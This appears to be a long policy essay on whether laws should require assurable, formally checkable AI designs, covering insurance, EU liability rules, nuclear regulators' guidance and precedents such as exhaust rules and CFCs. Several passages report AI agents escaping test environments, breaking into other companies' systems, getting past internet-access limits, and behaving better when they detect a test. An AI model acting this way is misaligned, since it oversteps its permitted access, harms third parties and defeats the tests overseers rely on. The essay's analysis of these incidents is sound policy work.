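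Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses automated proof to check whether a customer's access rules would let a stranger read private files. Its engineers reported in 2024 that they had replaced the program that authorizes access requests with a verified version that ran three times as fast. The figure is Amazon's own, but a plausible explanation is that engineers can rewrite critical code more boldly when a proof will expose any mistake.

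In the Airbus trial and at Amazon, therefore, assurance saved more than it cost. All these organisations were buying or building conventional software and hardware whose requirements engineers could write down precisely. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, describes the use of formal methods as growing but still marginal by lines of code, even for software of that kind.

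### What insurers reward

A buyer who can't judge an AI system might rely on an insurer to do it. If insurers charged less to cover assurable designs, buyers would have a reason to choose them. Insurers now favour some of these designs, but mostly by accident.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI as learning systems that are "trained on data" and can create content or responses. A classical planner or a set of hand-written rules is not trained on data, so a business using one should keep its cover. A trained network would fall under the exclusion even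 if a gatekeeper proved every output safe.

Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes the exclusion, which applies to claims arising from any use of artificial intelligence by anyone. Depending on how a policy defines "artificial intelligence", the exclusion could also apply to claims arising from an analyzable method.

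S&P Global reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American have all asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. Nobody knows how widely insurers will apply the exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer expects insurers to adopt them rapidly but says some may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend that its clients look elsewhere. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude it. Businesses with such policies have little reason to expect a lower premium for choosing an assurable design.

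Some insurers price AI risk directly. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized businesses cover for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, starting in January 2027. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently a system makes mistakes. This rewards a low measured error rate, which a trained network can achieve without anyone understanding how it works.

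Insurance for very large AI losses is scarce. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million, which would cover 5% of a $1 billion loss. The head of Testudo, a start-up that insures AI, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. This shortage could push developers towards safer designs, but they may instead carry the risk themselves. Some people in the industry want the US government to guarantee the liabilities, which would further weaken the incentive to adopt safer designs.

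### Liability for defective software

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective.

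The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. The company then has to rebut the presumption. A developer who can trace how a system reached its decision is better placed to do that than one with an unreadable network, which gives assurable designs an advantage. But if the harm came from something the specification left out, a court could still find that a product with a safety guarantee was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

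The directive doesn't cover many losses, and only individuals can claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. It also reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses their own AI agents cause. So a financial firm, which one might expect to want reliable agents, can avoid paying for some of the agents' mistakes.

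The directive also does little about the dangers that worry Russell most. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it protects only individuals, and a system still being tested may not count as a product on the market.

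The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 lawmakers were split over reviving such rules. Italy has meanwhile issued its own decree, in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, it lets people harmed by AI claim directly from the liability insurer and creates a presumption of causation that defendants can rebut.

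Any effect on what companies buy will take time to show. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft of its national law by early December, and the old rules will still apply to products already on sale. The UK's Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

### Sellers and the size of their market

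Several companies already sell some form of AI assurance. Since August 2025, Amazon has offered a service that translates a company's policy documents into formal rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon claims up to 99% accuracy in verification, but the translation can introduce the errors of meaning described earlier. Harmonic, whose trained model writes machine-checked mathematical proofs, raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, has raised about $9 million.

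All three companies build on trained networks, so their success would support the case for checking networks or making them readable, rather than abandoning them. Independent reports of banks, hospitals or airlines using these products are hard to find.

Ammann's revised thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme gives a rough idea of how large the market could become. The programme is looking for applications that would each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature, such as grid balancing, supply-chain management and clinical trial design. If the average application provides £500 million a year in benefits to society (about $650 million at $1.30 to the pound), buyers would pay only part of that. If they paid a fifth, each application would bring in $130 million a year, and it would take about 154 of them to match $20 billion, the annualised revenue that OpenAI alone had passed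 in 2025.

$20 billion ÷ ($650 million × 0.2) ≈ 154

Even if sellers could capture the entire benefit, it would take 31. The calculation is only illustrative, because the £500 million and the one-fifth share are guesses. It also leaves out work such as Intel's, which saves a company money without creating a product to sell. Still, the size of the difference matters, because revenue pays for research. Companies that sell assurance cannot come close to matching the investment in general-purpose models, so market demand is unlikely to close the capability gap.

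### Human review as a substitute

In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 118 British financial firms, three quarters of which already used AI. Apart from regulation, the biggest constraint on using it that firms named was the safety, security and robustness of the models. But only 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates most current AI agents, but it shows that regulated firms can adopt trained networks while worrying about their reliability, as long as people stay involved.

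Human review also fits existing law and insurance. The National Law Review gives the example of an AI system that invents a critical detail in its notes of a medical consultation. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, the resulting claim is ordinary malpractice, and the doctor's professional insurance should pay unless the policy excludes AI. If the notes trigger a prescription without anyone reading them, coverage is much less clear. Italy's decree requires qualified people to review AI output before the police can rely on it in decisions about individuals. A buyer can meet such conditions with whichever model performs best, without writing a formal specification.

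Suppose a travel insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and it costs £10 for an employee to decide one from scratch. Formal rules can correctly decide 60% of the claims, leaving staff to decide the rest at a cost of £400,000. Alternatively, a trained network can draft each decision for 20p and an employee can check each draft for £2, for a total of £220,000. If the network is wrong on 3% of claims and reviewers catch four out of five of its mistakes, 600 wrong decisions get through.

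Ignoring other costs, the network with human review saves £180,000, or £300 for each mistake that gets through. The insurer should prefer the rules only if the average mistake costs it more than £300. A fault in a processor or a metro line costs far more, which helps explain why Intel and RATP paid for proofs. A wrongly refused travel claim might cost a customer £500, but if most customers give up without complaining, the insurer bears little of that loss. The new directive would not change the insurer's calculation, because the customer has lost only money.

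## Keeping assurable designs for high-stakes uses and trained models elsewhere

If proofs pay for themselves on a metro line but not in a travel insurer's claims office, a law could require them only on the metro line. Under this compromise, companies would need assurable designs only where a failure can kill someone, and could go on selling chatbots, coding assistants and translation built on trained networks. Rudin limits her case for interpretable models to high-stakes decisions, and Russell's proposal to bar AI from the nuclear launch chain is a very narrow version of the same idea.

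Requiring assurable designs only for high-stakes uses keeps most of the commercial value of trained networks, so it weakens every premise of the competitiveness objection. Train control and reactor shutdown have precise written requirements, which is where analyzable methods work best. Buyers in those fields already answer to safety regulators, and a rule for them wouldn't halt a country's AI industry. But driving and reading brain scans are high-stakes too, and the best systems for those jobs depend on trained networks. The competitive disadvantage therefore depends on which uses the rule covers and what the law requires for them.

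### A list of uses

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by how they are used. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) defines high-risk systems as those used in sensitive areas where they can affect people's rights or safety. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among these areas. A separate class covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

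The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, so a network that ranks job applicants is high-risk but one that ranks holiday photographs is not. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, document the design and data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. A trained network can meet all of these requirements, and the Act doesn't require anything like the lift proof.

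Even these duties have been hard to put into effect. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this date worried businesses because standards and technical guidelines were missing. On 29 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a delay of 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Council's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the same law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission may add AI requirements under the machinery regulation. A minister from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". Worries about competitiveness therefore helped to delay even rules that let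 developers use trained networks.

### Functions inside a nuclear plant

"Critical infrastructure" is a broad category. A single rule for a whole nuclear power station would treat the system that shuts down the reactor the same as the one that schedules the cleaners. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), instead sorts AI by what it does in the plant, based on how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts.

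| | People can check the output before acting on it | The system acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Operators may have more freedom to use AI | People have less time to correct a fault, so the operator must keep the model up to date |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Robust checking of every output, for example when AI helps design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures, for example when it controls or protects the plant |

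The paper gives advocates of assurable designs some support, though it is not formal guidance. Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails. The regulators conclude that AI may be the wrong choice for some jobs. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they depend on and notice when one malfunctions, which nobody can do with a large trained network. The regulators also know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail.

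They still allow for such components. Conventional equipment can keep the AI's outputs within safe limits. A risky component may also remove a larger risk. For example, a robot that takes over work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, could damage the cabinet, but it spares a person the radiation dose. A rule that allowed only assurable designs near radioactive material could mean that a person continues to do the work and receive the dose.

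*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), similarly concludes that AI components cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. One reason, which applies well beyond nuclear power, is that engineers use a neural network when they can't write down the right response to every input, so they have no complete specification to test it against. If they could write one, they could probably build the function without AI.

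In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), regulators and nuclear companies examined two possible uses of neural networks: finding defects in X-ray images of welds, and separating intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste. Each network would do one task, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before it entered service. The participants found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but ONR stressed that these findings are not a formal regulatory position.

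Evidence is scarce even for these narrow tasks. Manufacturers make nuclear welds so carefully that few defects exist to train or test a network on. If a company tested a network on 50 real defects and the network found them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 6% under the 3/*n* rule.

ONR wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater consequences. It reports that research has not yet found a suitable way to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences, but it sees signs that the design of the surrounding system could make some applications safe enough. In the United States, NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and judged them generally sufficient for AI. Both regulators thus expect to decide case by case, so which plant functions may use trained models will probably change as evidence accumulates.

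A function can also look harmless and still put the reactor at risk. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that reads a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down by mistake more often, and the reactor's safety systems may have to respond each time.

Suppose a turbine shuts down by mistake once every two years, the reactor has to shut down each time, and the reactor's protection system fails once in 100,000 attempts. The protection system will then fail during a mistaken turbine shutdown about once in 200,000 years. If less maintenance raises the number of mistaken shutdowns to three a year, this will happen about once in 33,000 years, even though the protection system hasn't changed. An analyst can catch this problem by following the consequences of reduced maintenance that far, but will miss it by looking only at the label "maintenance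 planning".

### A limit on what a system can do

In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the AI-risk advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed classifying AI systems by their capabilities, regardless of where people use them. The website for his essay Keep The Future Human describes three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He believes nobody should build a system with high levels of all three until people can guarantee that it is secure.

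Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. The chapter *Engineering the future* in Keep The Future Human gives as examples a program that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable at one game). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but also more dangerous, and need major efforts to manage.

Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI". People would make the important decisions, and a tool that acts by itself would need guaranteed limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability for some event and a reason to believe that probability. The best reason would be a proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. He hopes AI will help engineers prove such properties of large programs, including software wrapped around a model.

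He expects society to lose "surprisingly little". Researchers with powerful tools could still speed up medicine and physics, and companies would spend their money on smaller, more specialised systems. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real loss.

That cost looks higher at the end of 2026 than it did when he wrote. Developers now offer general models as agents that can work for long periods without help, and the best come close to combining all three properties. Most leading laboratories are betting on such agents, as Bengio acknowledged, so adopting Aguirre's line would give up far more commercial value than adopting the EU's list or the nuclear regulators' grid.

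The line is also hard to enforce. Aguirre would allow systems in which ordinary software and several limited AI components work together under human control, even if the whole is general and highly capable. But a user can make a capable question-answering model autonomous with a few lines of code by running it in a loop, as Hatfield-Dodds described. A regulator would have to judge the assembled system, which may not exist until after the model is sold.

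### Harm from an unlisted setting

Reserving assurable designs for high-stakes uses works well when a system can do harm only in its assigned job. A network that reads weld images can miss a crack, but it can't attack a hospital. A general model that writes programs and has an internet connection might be able to, even if its assigned job is harmless.

Incidents in 2026 showed that this worry is real. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past the limits on its internet access. None of these agents was yet in use, let alone running a power station or choosing anyone's medical treatment, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

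These incidents are a good reason for legislators to add the testing and training of agents to the list. But if they add each setting only after something goes wrong there, the list will always come too late for the first accident in that setting. The incidents were break-ins, so they are stronger evidence about where harm can begin than about how bad it can get.

The number of unlisted uses also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 agents work in listed uses, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, and 10 million work elsewhere, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Each listed agent is a hundred times more dangerous, but the listed uses cause an average of one serious incident a year and the others cause ten. A law that made every listed use perfectly safe would reduce the total from 11 to 10. For narrow systems such as photo sorters, the risk would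 be close to zero. The problem comes from using general agents in ordinary jobs, where the compromise has the most commercial appeal.

### Informal use and machine-written code

Staff can also bring a general model into critical work. For example, an engineer at a plant that allows no AI in its safety systems might ask a chatbot to summarise a valve's fault history and use the summary to decide how often to inspect the valve. A trained network has then influenced how well the safety system is maintained, even though the system itself doesn't contain one.

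Figures on how often this happens are hard to find, but interest in using AI for such work is clear. A strategy document from the UK's Nuclear Institute, a professional body, calls for guidance on using generative AI in technical documents, modelling and safety cases. New Civil Engineer reported, in an item reposted in Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), that ONR was reviewing the use of AI to help draft nuclear safety assessments. A regulator can supervise these open uses much more easily than an employee's private ones.

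Adelard warns that people who overestimate an AI system may use it for jobs nobody has assured it for, and that fluent mistakes are hard to spot. Requiring a person to approve the result doesn't fully solve this because, as CNSC, ONR and NRC point out, people may stop checking a system that is usually right. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This could deter a company from installing such a tool without evidence, but it will do less to stop an individual engineer from using one through a browser.

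Trained models can also affect high-stakes systems by writing their software. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant could exclude every trained network and still buy a pump controller programmed by a language model. This problem is easier to address, because the code can still be checked after the model has written it. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest asking whether a software tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. Engineers can often verify the code if they have a full specification and the source code, but a buyer who receives only a sealed product has to rely on the supplier's evidence.

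### Capability limits and checked interfaces

Supporters of the division can answer the main objection by adding a limit based on capability. The AI Act already has one, alongside its list of uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks, however customers plan to use the model. These duties are much lighter than Aguirre's ban and require no safety guarantee, but they apply to models that a list of uses misses.

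A fixed limit soon applies to ordinary products when capabilities grow quickly. Suppose a law barred agents above some time horizon, and the leading models' horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. If those models started at a tenth of the limit, they would reach it after log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about 12 months. Legislators would then have to raise the limit or hold back products that companies were about to sell.

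Regulators could also require checks on commands sent to the equipment that needs protecting. For example, a grid operator could fit each substation with a gatekeeper that rejects any command outside proven safe limits. The gatekeeper would stop a dangerous command whether it came from the operator's own planning network, an employee who copied it from a chatbot, or an agent that had escaped a test on another continent.

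Assurable designs in high-stakes uses can therefore protect people from general models running elsewhere, a benefit the objection leaves out. The DARPA trials, in which hackers could not break out of a compartment on a verified system, suggest that such barriers can hold. But a gatekeeper protects only against what passes through it. It can't help if an agent persuades an engineer to switch it off, or helps someone make a weapon without using any protected equipment. It also doesn't protect companies like Hugging Face if their systems are not on the list of critical systems.

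Reserving assurable designs for high-stakes uses can thus reduce accidents in functions with clear requirements and attacks that must pass through a checked interface. This can be done with little sacrifice if regulators still allow trained networks where nothing else works as well. But it leaves most of the danger from general-purpose agents, which Russell most wants to prevent. A strict capability limit would address more of that danger, but it would restrict the products from which developers hope to earn the most, so the competitiveness objection to it is almost as strong as the objection to a general ban.

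## Laws that forced an industry to change its technology

A government that restricted deep-learning products would be making an industry give up its best technology for a safer one that does less. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether any government has done this before. Some think governments obviously have, because safety rules constantly make cars, buildings and medicines more expensive. Sceptics reply that such rules mostly add precautions to a technology people keep. They want a case where a product served its buyers but harmed everyone else, and society deliberately developed a replacement that worked on a different principle and was slightly worse for the buyer. They consider solar power the strongest candidate, but doubt that policy deserves much of the credit for it.

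The nearest precedents are technology-forcing regulations. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe two ways to write such a rule. A performance standard sets a result, such as grams of pollutant per mile, and lets companies choose how to reach it. A technology standard, or design standard, specifies the device or method companies must use.

### Car exhausts

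The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set a performance standard that required 1975 car models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, cutting the limit from 34 grams per mile to 3.4. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, report that Congress deliberately set the limits beyond what existing technology could achieve. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them.

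The engineer Eugene Houdry had already developed a possible solution in the 1950s, a catalytic converter that made exhaust gases less harmful. But the lead in petrol ruined it, and carmakers showed little interest. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) recounts that Chrysler's head of emission control gave a talk that same year entitled "We've done the job", in which he put the cost of further cuts at $10 billion. In *Clean Air Act of 1970*, the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford warning that the 1970 bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

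Production continued, but the deadlines slipped. The table, based on Chen and colleagues' figures, gives the national limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit for 1970 models | Original target | Limit for 1975 models | Year the original target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 4.1 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
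| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Even in 1981 and 1982, about a third of new petrol cars had waivers from the carbon monoxide limit. Regulators also had trouble telling whether a carmaker was unable or unwilling to comply. Chrysler said it could not meet the standards, but it was spending only 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford. An AI developer could likewise neglect assurance research and then report that nobody can meet the standard.

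Even the weaker 1975 limits made almost all carmakers install converters, and oil companies had to supply unleaded petrol for them. Honda met the limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which a design standard might have ruled out. By 1981 the pollution equipment cost roughly $875 to $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars. Chen and colleagues found that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales. Carmakers had usually overestimated the costs and regulators had underestimated them, but the carmakers' errors were larger. Cars today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026).

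The case of car emission controls supports the adoption premise of the competitiveness objection, but not its conclusion. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that a buyer would not voluntarily pay extra for emission controls, even if society needed them. Once the law covered every new car, no manufacturer could win customers by leaving the controls out.

The sceptics can fairly object that the converter was added to the petrol engine and did not replace it, much like a gatekeeper attached to a trained network. The engine did change later, because the converter needed a steady mixture of fuel and air, which engineers used sensors and computers to provide. Johnson notes that nobody in the 1970s expected pollution rules to lead to computer-controlled cars.

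The same carmakers got out of a similar rule on crash protection. In 1970 the government ordered them to equip front seats by July 1973 with devices that protect people automatically, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors offered airbags from 1974 to 1976, sold only 10,000 cars with them, and gave up. No American company made airbags standard across its domestic range until Chrysler did in 1988, and by then customers were more willing to pay for safety.

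Lee and colleagues describe one explanation, that the road safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency needed an act of Congress for any long delay. They think this neglects how hard the two devices were to develop. Their patent counts don't settle the question, because patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s for both emission controls and safety equipment. A burst of research therefore doesn't guarantee that the product will arrive on time.

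### New medicines

The 1962 amendments to American drug law are the closest precedent for Russell's burden-of-proof rule. Until then, a manufacturer had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. The amendments required evidence that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and let the FDA stop or change human trials. They set a new standard of evidence, not a deadline for inventing something, and researchers already knew how to run controlled trials.

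Congress acted after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law, but doctors had given it to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug. Ten deformed babies were born to American women who had received it this way, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

The new rules added a great deal of work. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

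In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of that fall the law had caused. He built a model that predicts the number of new drugs from past prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted it to the years up to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them.

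He then estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer good drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The estimated net loss of $250 million to $350 million was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Seidman calls the policy community's reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly" and says that Peltzman's analysis relies on "a long chain of assumptions". One questionable assumption is that the number of new drugs introduced each year would have recovered without the law. That number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explains the drop and predicts a recovery, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data.

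A comparison with Britain gives a smaller but still large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for those later years. He argues that the 54% is too low because the American law also discouraged British companies that wanted to sell in the United States. These figures leave out any gain in safety. Peltzman analysed that separately, but nobody could estimate it well because it depends on how many disasters like thalidomide the law prevented.

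A burden-of-proof rule can therefore more than halve the flow of new products without shutting down an industry. Patients kept most of the drugs they already had while new ones went through trials. But the amendments didn't require companies to replace one kind of drug with another, so they show what is lost when a law demands proof and offer little evidence about whether a law can get a safer design built.

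### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol comes closer to what the sceptics want. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The harm fell on everyone, and a refrigerator owner gained almost nothing from switching.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s, and later amendments changed this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

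Substitutes were already available or partly developed. Companies had other propellants for spray cans, and Lee and colleagues report that new pump sprays were cheaper than the cans they replaced. For refrigerators, chemists knew of suitable gases that nobody yet made on a large scale. The chemical company DuPont had worked on these gases in the 1970s but mostly stopped around 1980, when it saw no prospect of a rule that would create a market. It resumed after treaty negotiations became serious.

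The world has since almost eliminated CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Because CFCs harmed others, the treaty replaced a product that buyers preferred, and it did so within about ten years in rich countries. But a refrigerator with a new gas works on the same principle as the old one. Many of the replacement gases also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. The original requirement did not cover that harm, and a specification for an AI system can omit a harm in the same way.

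### Electric cars

In 1990 California required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, so companies had to replace the engine itself. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January, but its lead-acid batteries were heavy and gave it a short range.

Expert advisers told the regulators in 1995 that better batteries would not be ready in time. The next year California dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10% quota for 2003. It later weakened that quota by letting companies meet much of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, did not pass 10% of new sales in the state until about 2021.

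The mandate may have kept some research going, but the lithium-ion batteries that eventually made electric cars practical were first developed for portable electronics. A law can put pressure on an industry that doesn't have the technology it needs to comply. Political support for the law also has to last until that technology is developed. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the Trump administration is revoking the waivers that let the state set stricter standards than the rest of the country.

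### How assurable AI compares

Four conditions help explain why the rules on exhausts and CFCs succeeded and the first electric car mandate didn't. The table applies these conditions to AI systems that do narrow jobs with a written specification, such as train control, and to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots and agents.

| Condition | Exhausts | CFCs | Electric cars in 1990 | AI for narrow jobs | General-purpose AI |
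|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute is close | Yes | Yes | No | Often | No |
| Inspectors can measure compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Regulators control a large market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| People can tolerate delay | Yes | Yes, for some years | Yes | Usually | Disputed |

General-purpose AI does worst on whether a substitute is available. For this reason, Russell said in 2023 that lawmakers could not yet mandate a safe template. Extending his comparison with nuclear reactors, he wrote that existing methods of making language models safer after training "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". His own approach is assistance games, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. In a note, he called this approach "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a required template.

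The Clean Air Act suggests a way around this problem, because Congress limited emissions without naming a device. But a performance standard needs a measure such as grams per mile, and Russell had none for existential risk either. So in 2023 lawmakers could write neither a design standard nor a performance standard for the danger that worried him most. LawZero's 2026 safety case is a step towards a template, but it has not yet been shown to hold at the scale of the leading models.

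For narrow jobs, both kinds of standard are possible. A legislature could require a machine-checked proof that a railway's software never lets two trains onto the same section of track at the same time, and give suppliers five years to produce it. The Paris metro's suppliers showed in the 1990s that such proofs are affordable.

Compliance is also harder to measure for general systems. Even a clear numerical limit can fail if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. A language model may likewise behave better when it detects a test, even if no engineer intended this. A proof that covers every input removes this problem, but only for requirements that someone has managed to specify.

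On market control, AI looks more like the successful cases. Johnson explains that California bought so many cars that manufacturers could almost treat its rules as national ones. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they too want access to the American market. The US government also has some power over who can use these models. In 2026 it briefly stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*. The table entry is "partly" because people can copy a model far more easily than a car.

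Whether people can tolerate delay depends on how dangerous AI is. Smog did serious harm while carmakers worked on the converter, but a country could wait until 1981 and still benefit from cleaner cars. If general-purpose AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, allowing developers to sell unsafe systems for eleven years while they looked for a better design would defeat the purpose of the law. At the latest reported rate of progress, the leading models' time horizons would grow about tenfold during even the one-year extension that carmakers received in 1973. A government could avoid this by holding new products back until they pass, as the drug amendments did, but it would then have to accept fewer new products.

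### What AI laws require now

Lawmakers have not tried to force a change in AI design. These are the main relevant measures from 2025 and 2026 in Europe and the United States.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In application since August 2025 | Document the model; for the largest models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
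| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Do not offer AI as therapy or let it make treatment decisions |
| White House accord | Six companies signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls and use outside auditors; voluntary |

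None of these measures requires a particular design or a numerical safety guarantee. The numerical thresholds in the EU and California laws mostly determine whom the laws cover. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to define which risks they will accept, but lets them choose the levels. Illinois bans one use of AI, even for systems proven safe.

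New York came closest to making a model's release depend on its safety. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition and followed California's approach.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers with powers delegated by the state. The AI industry would fund the body, which would cover any model scoring above set thresholds on chosen benchmarks. According to the passage Marcus quotes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass before deployment in the United States.

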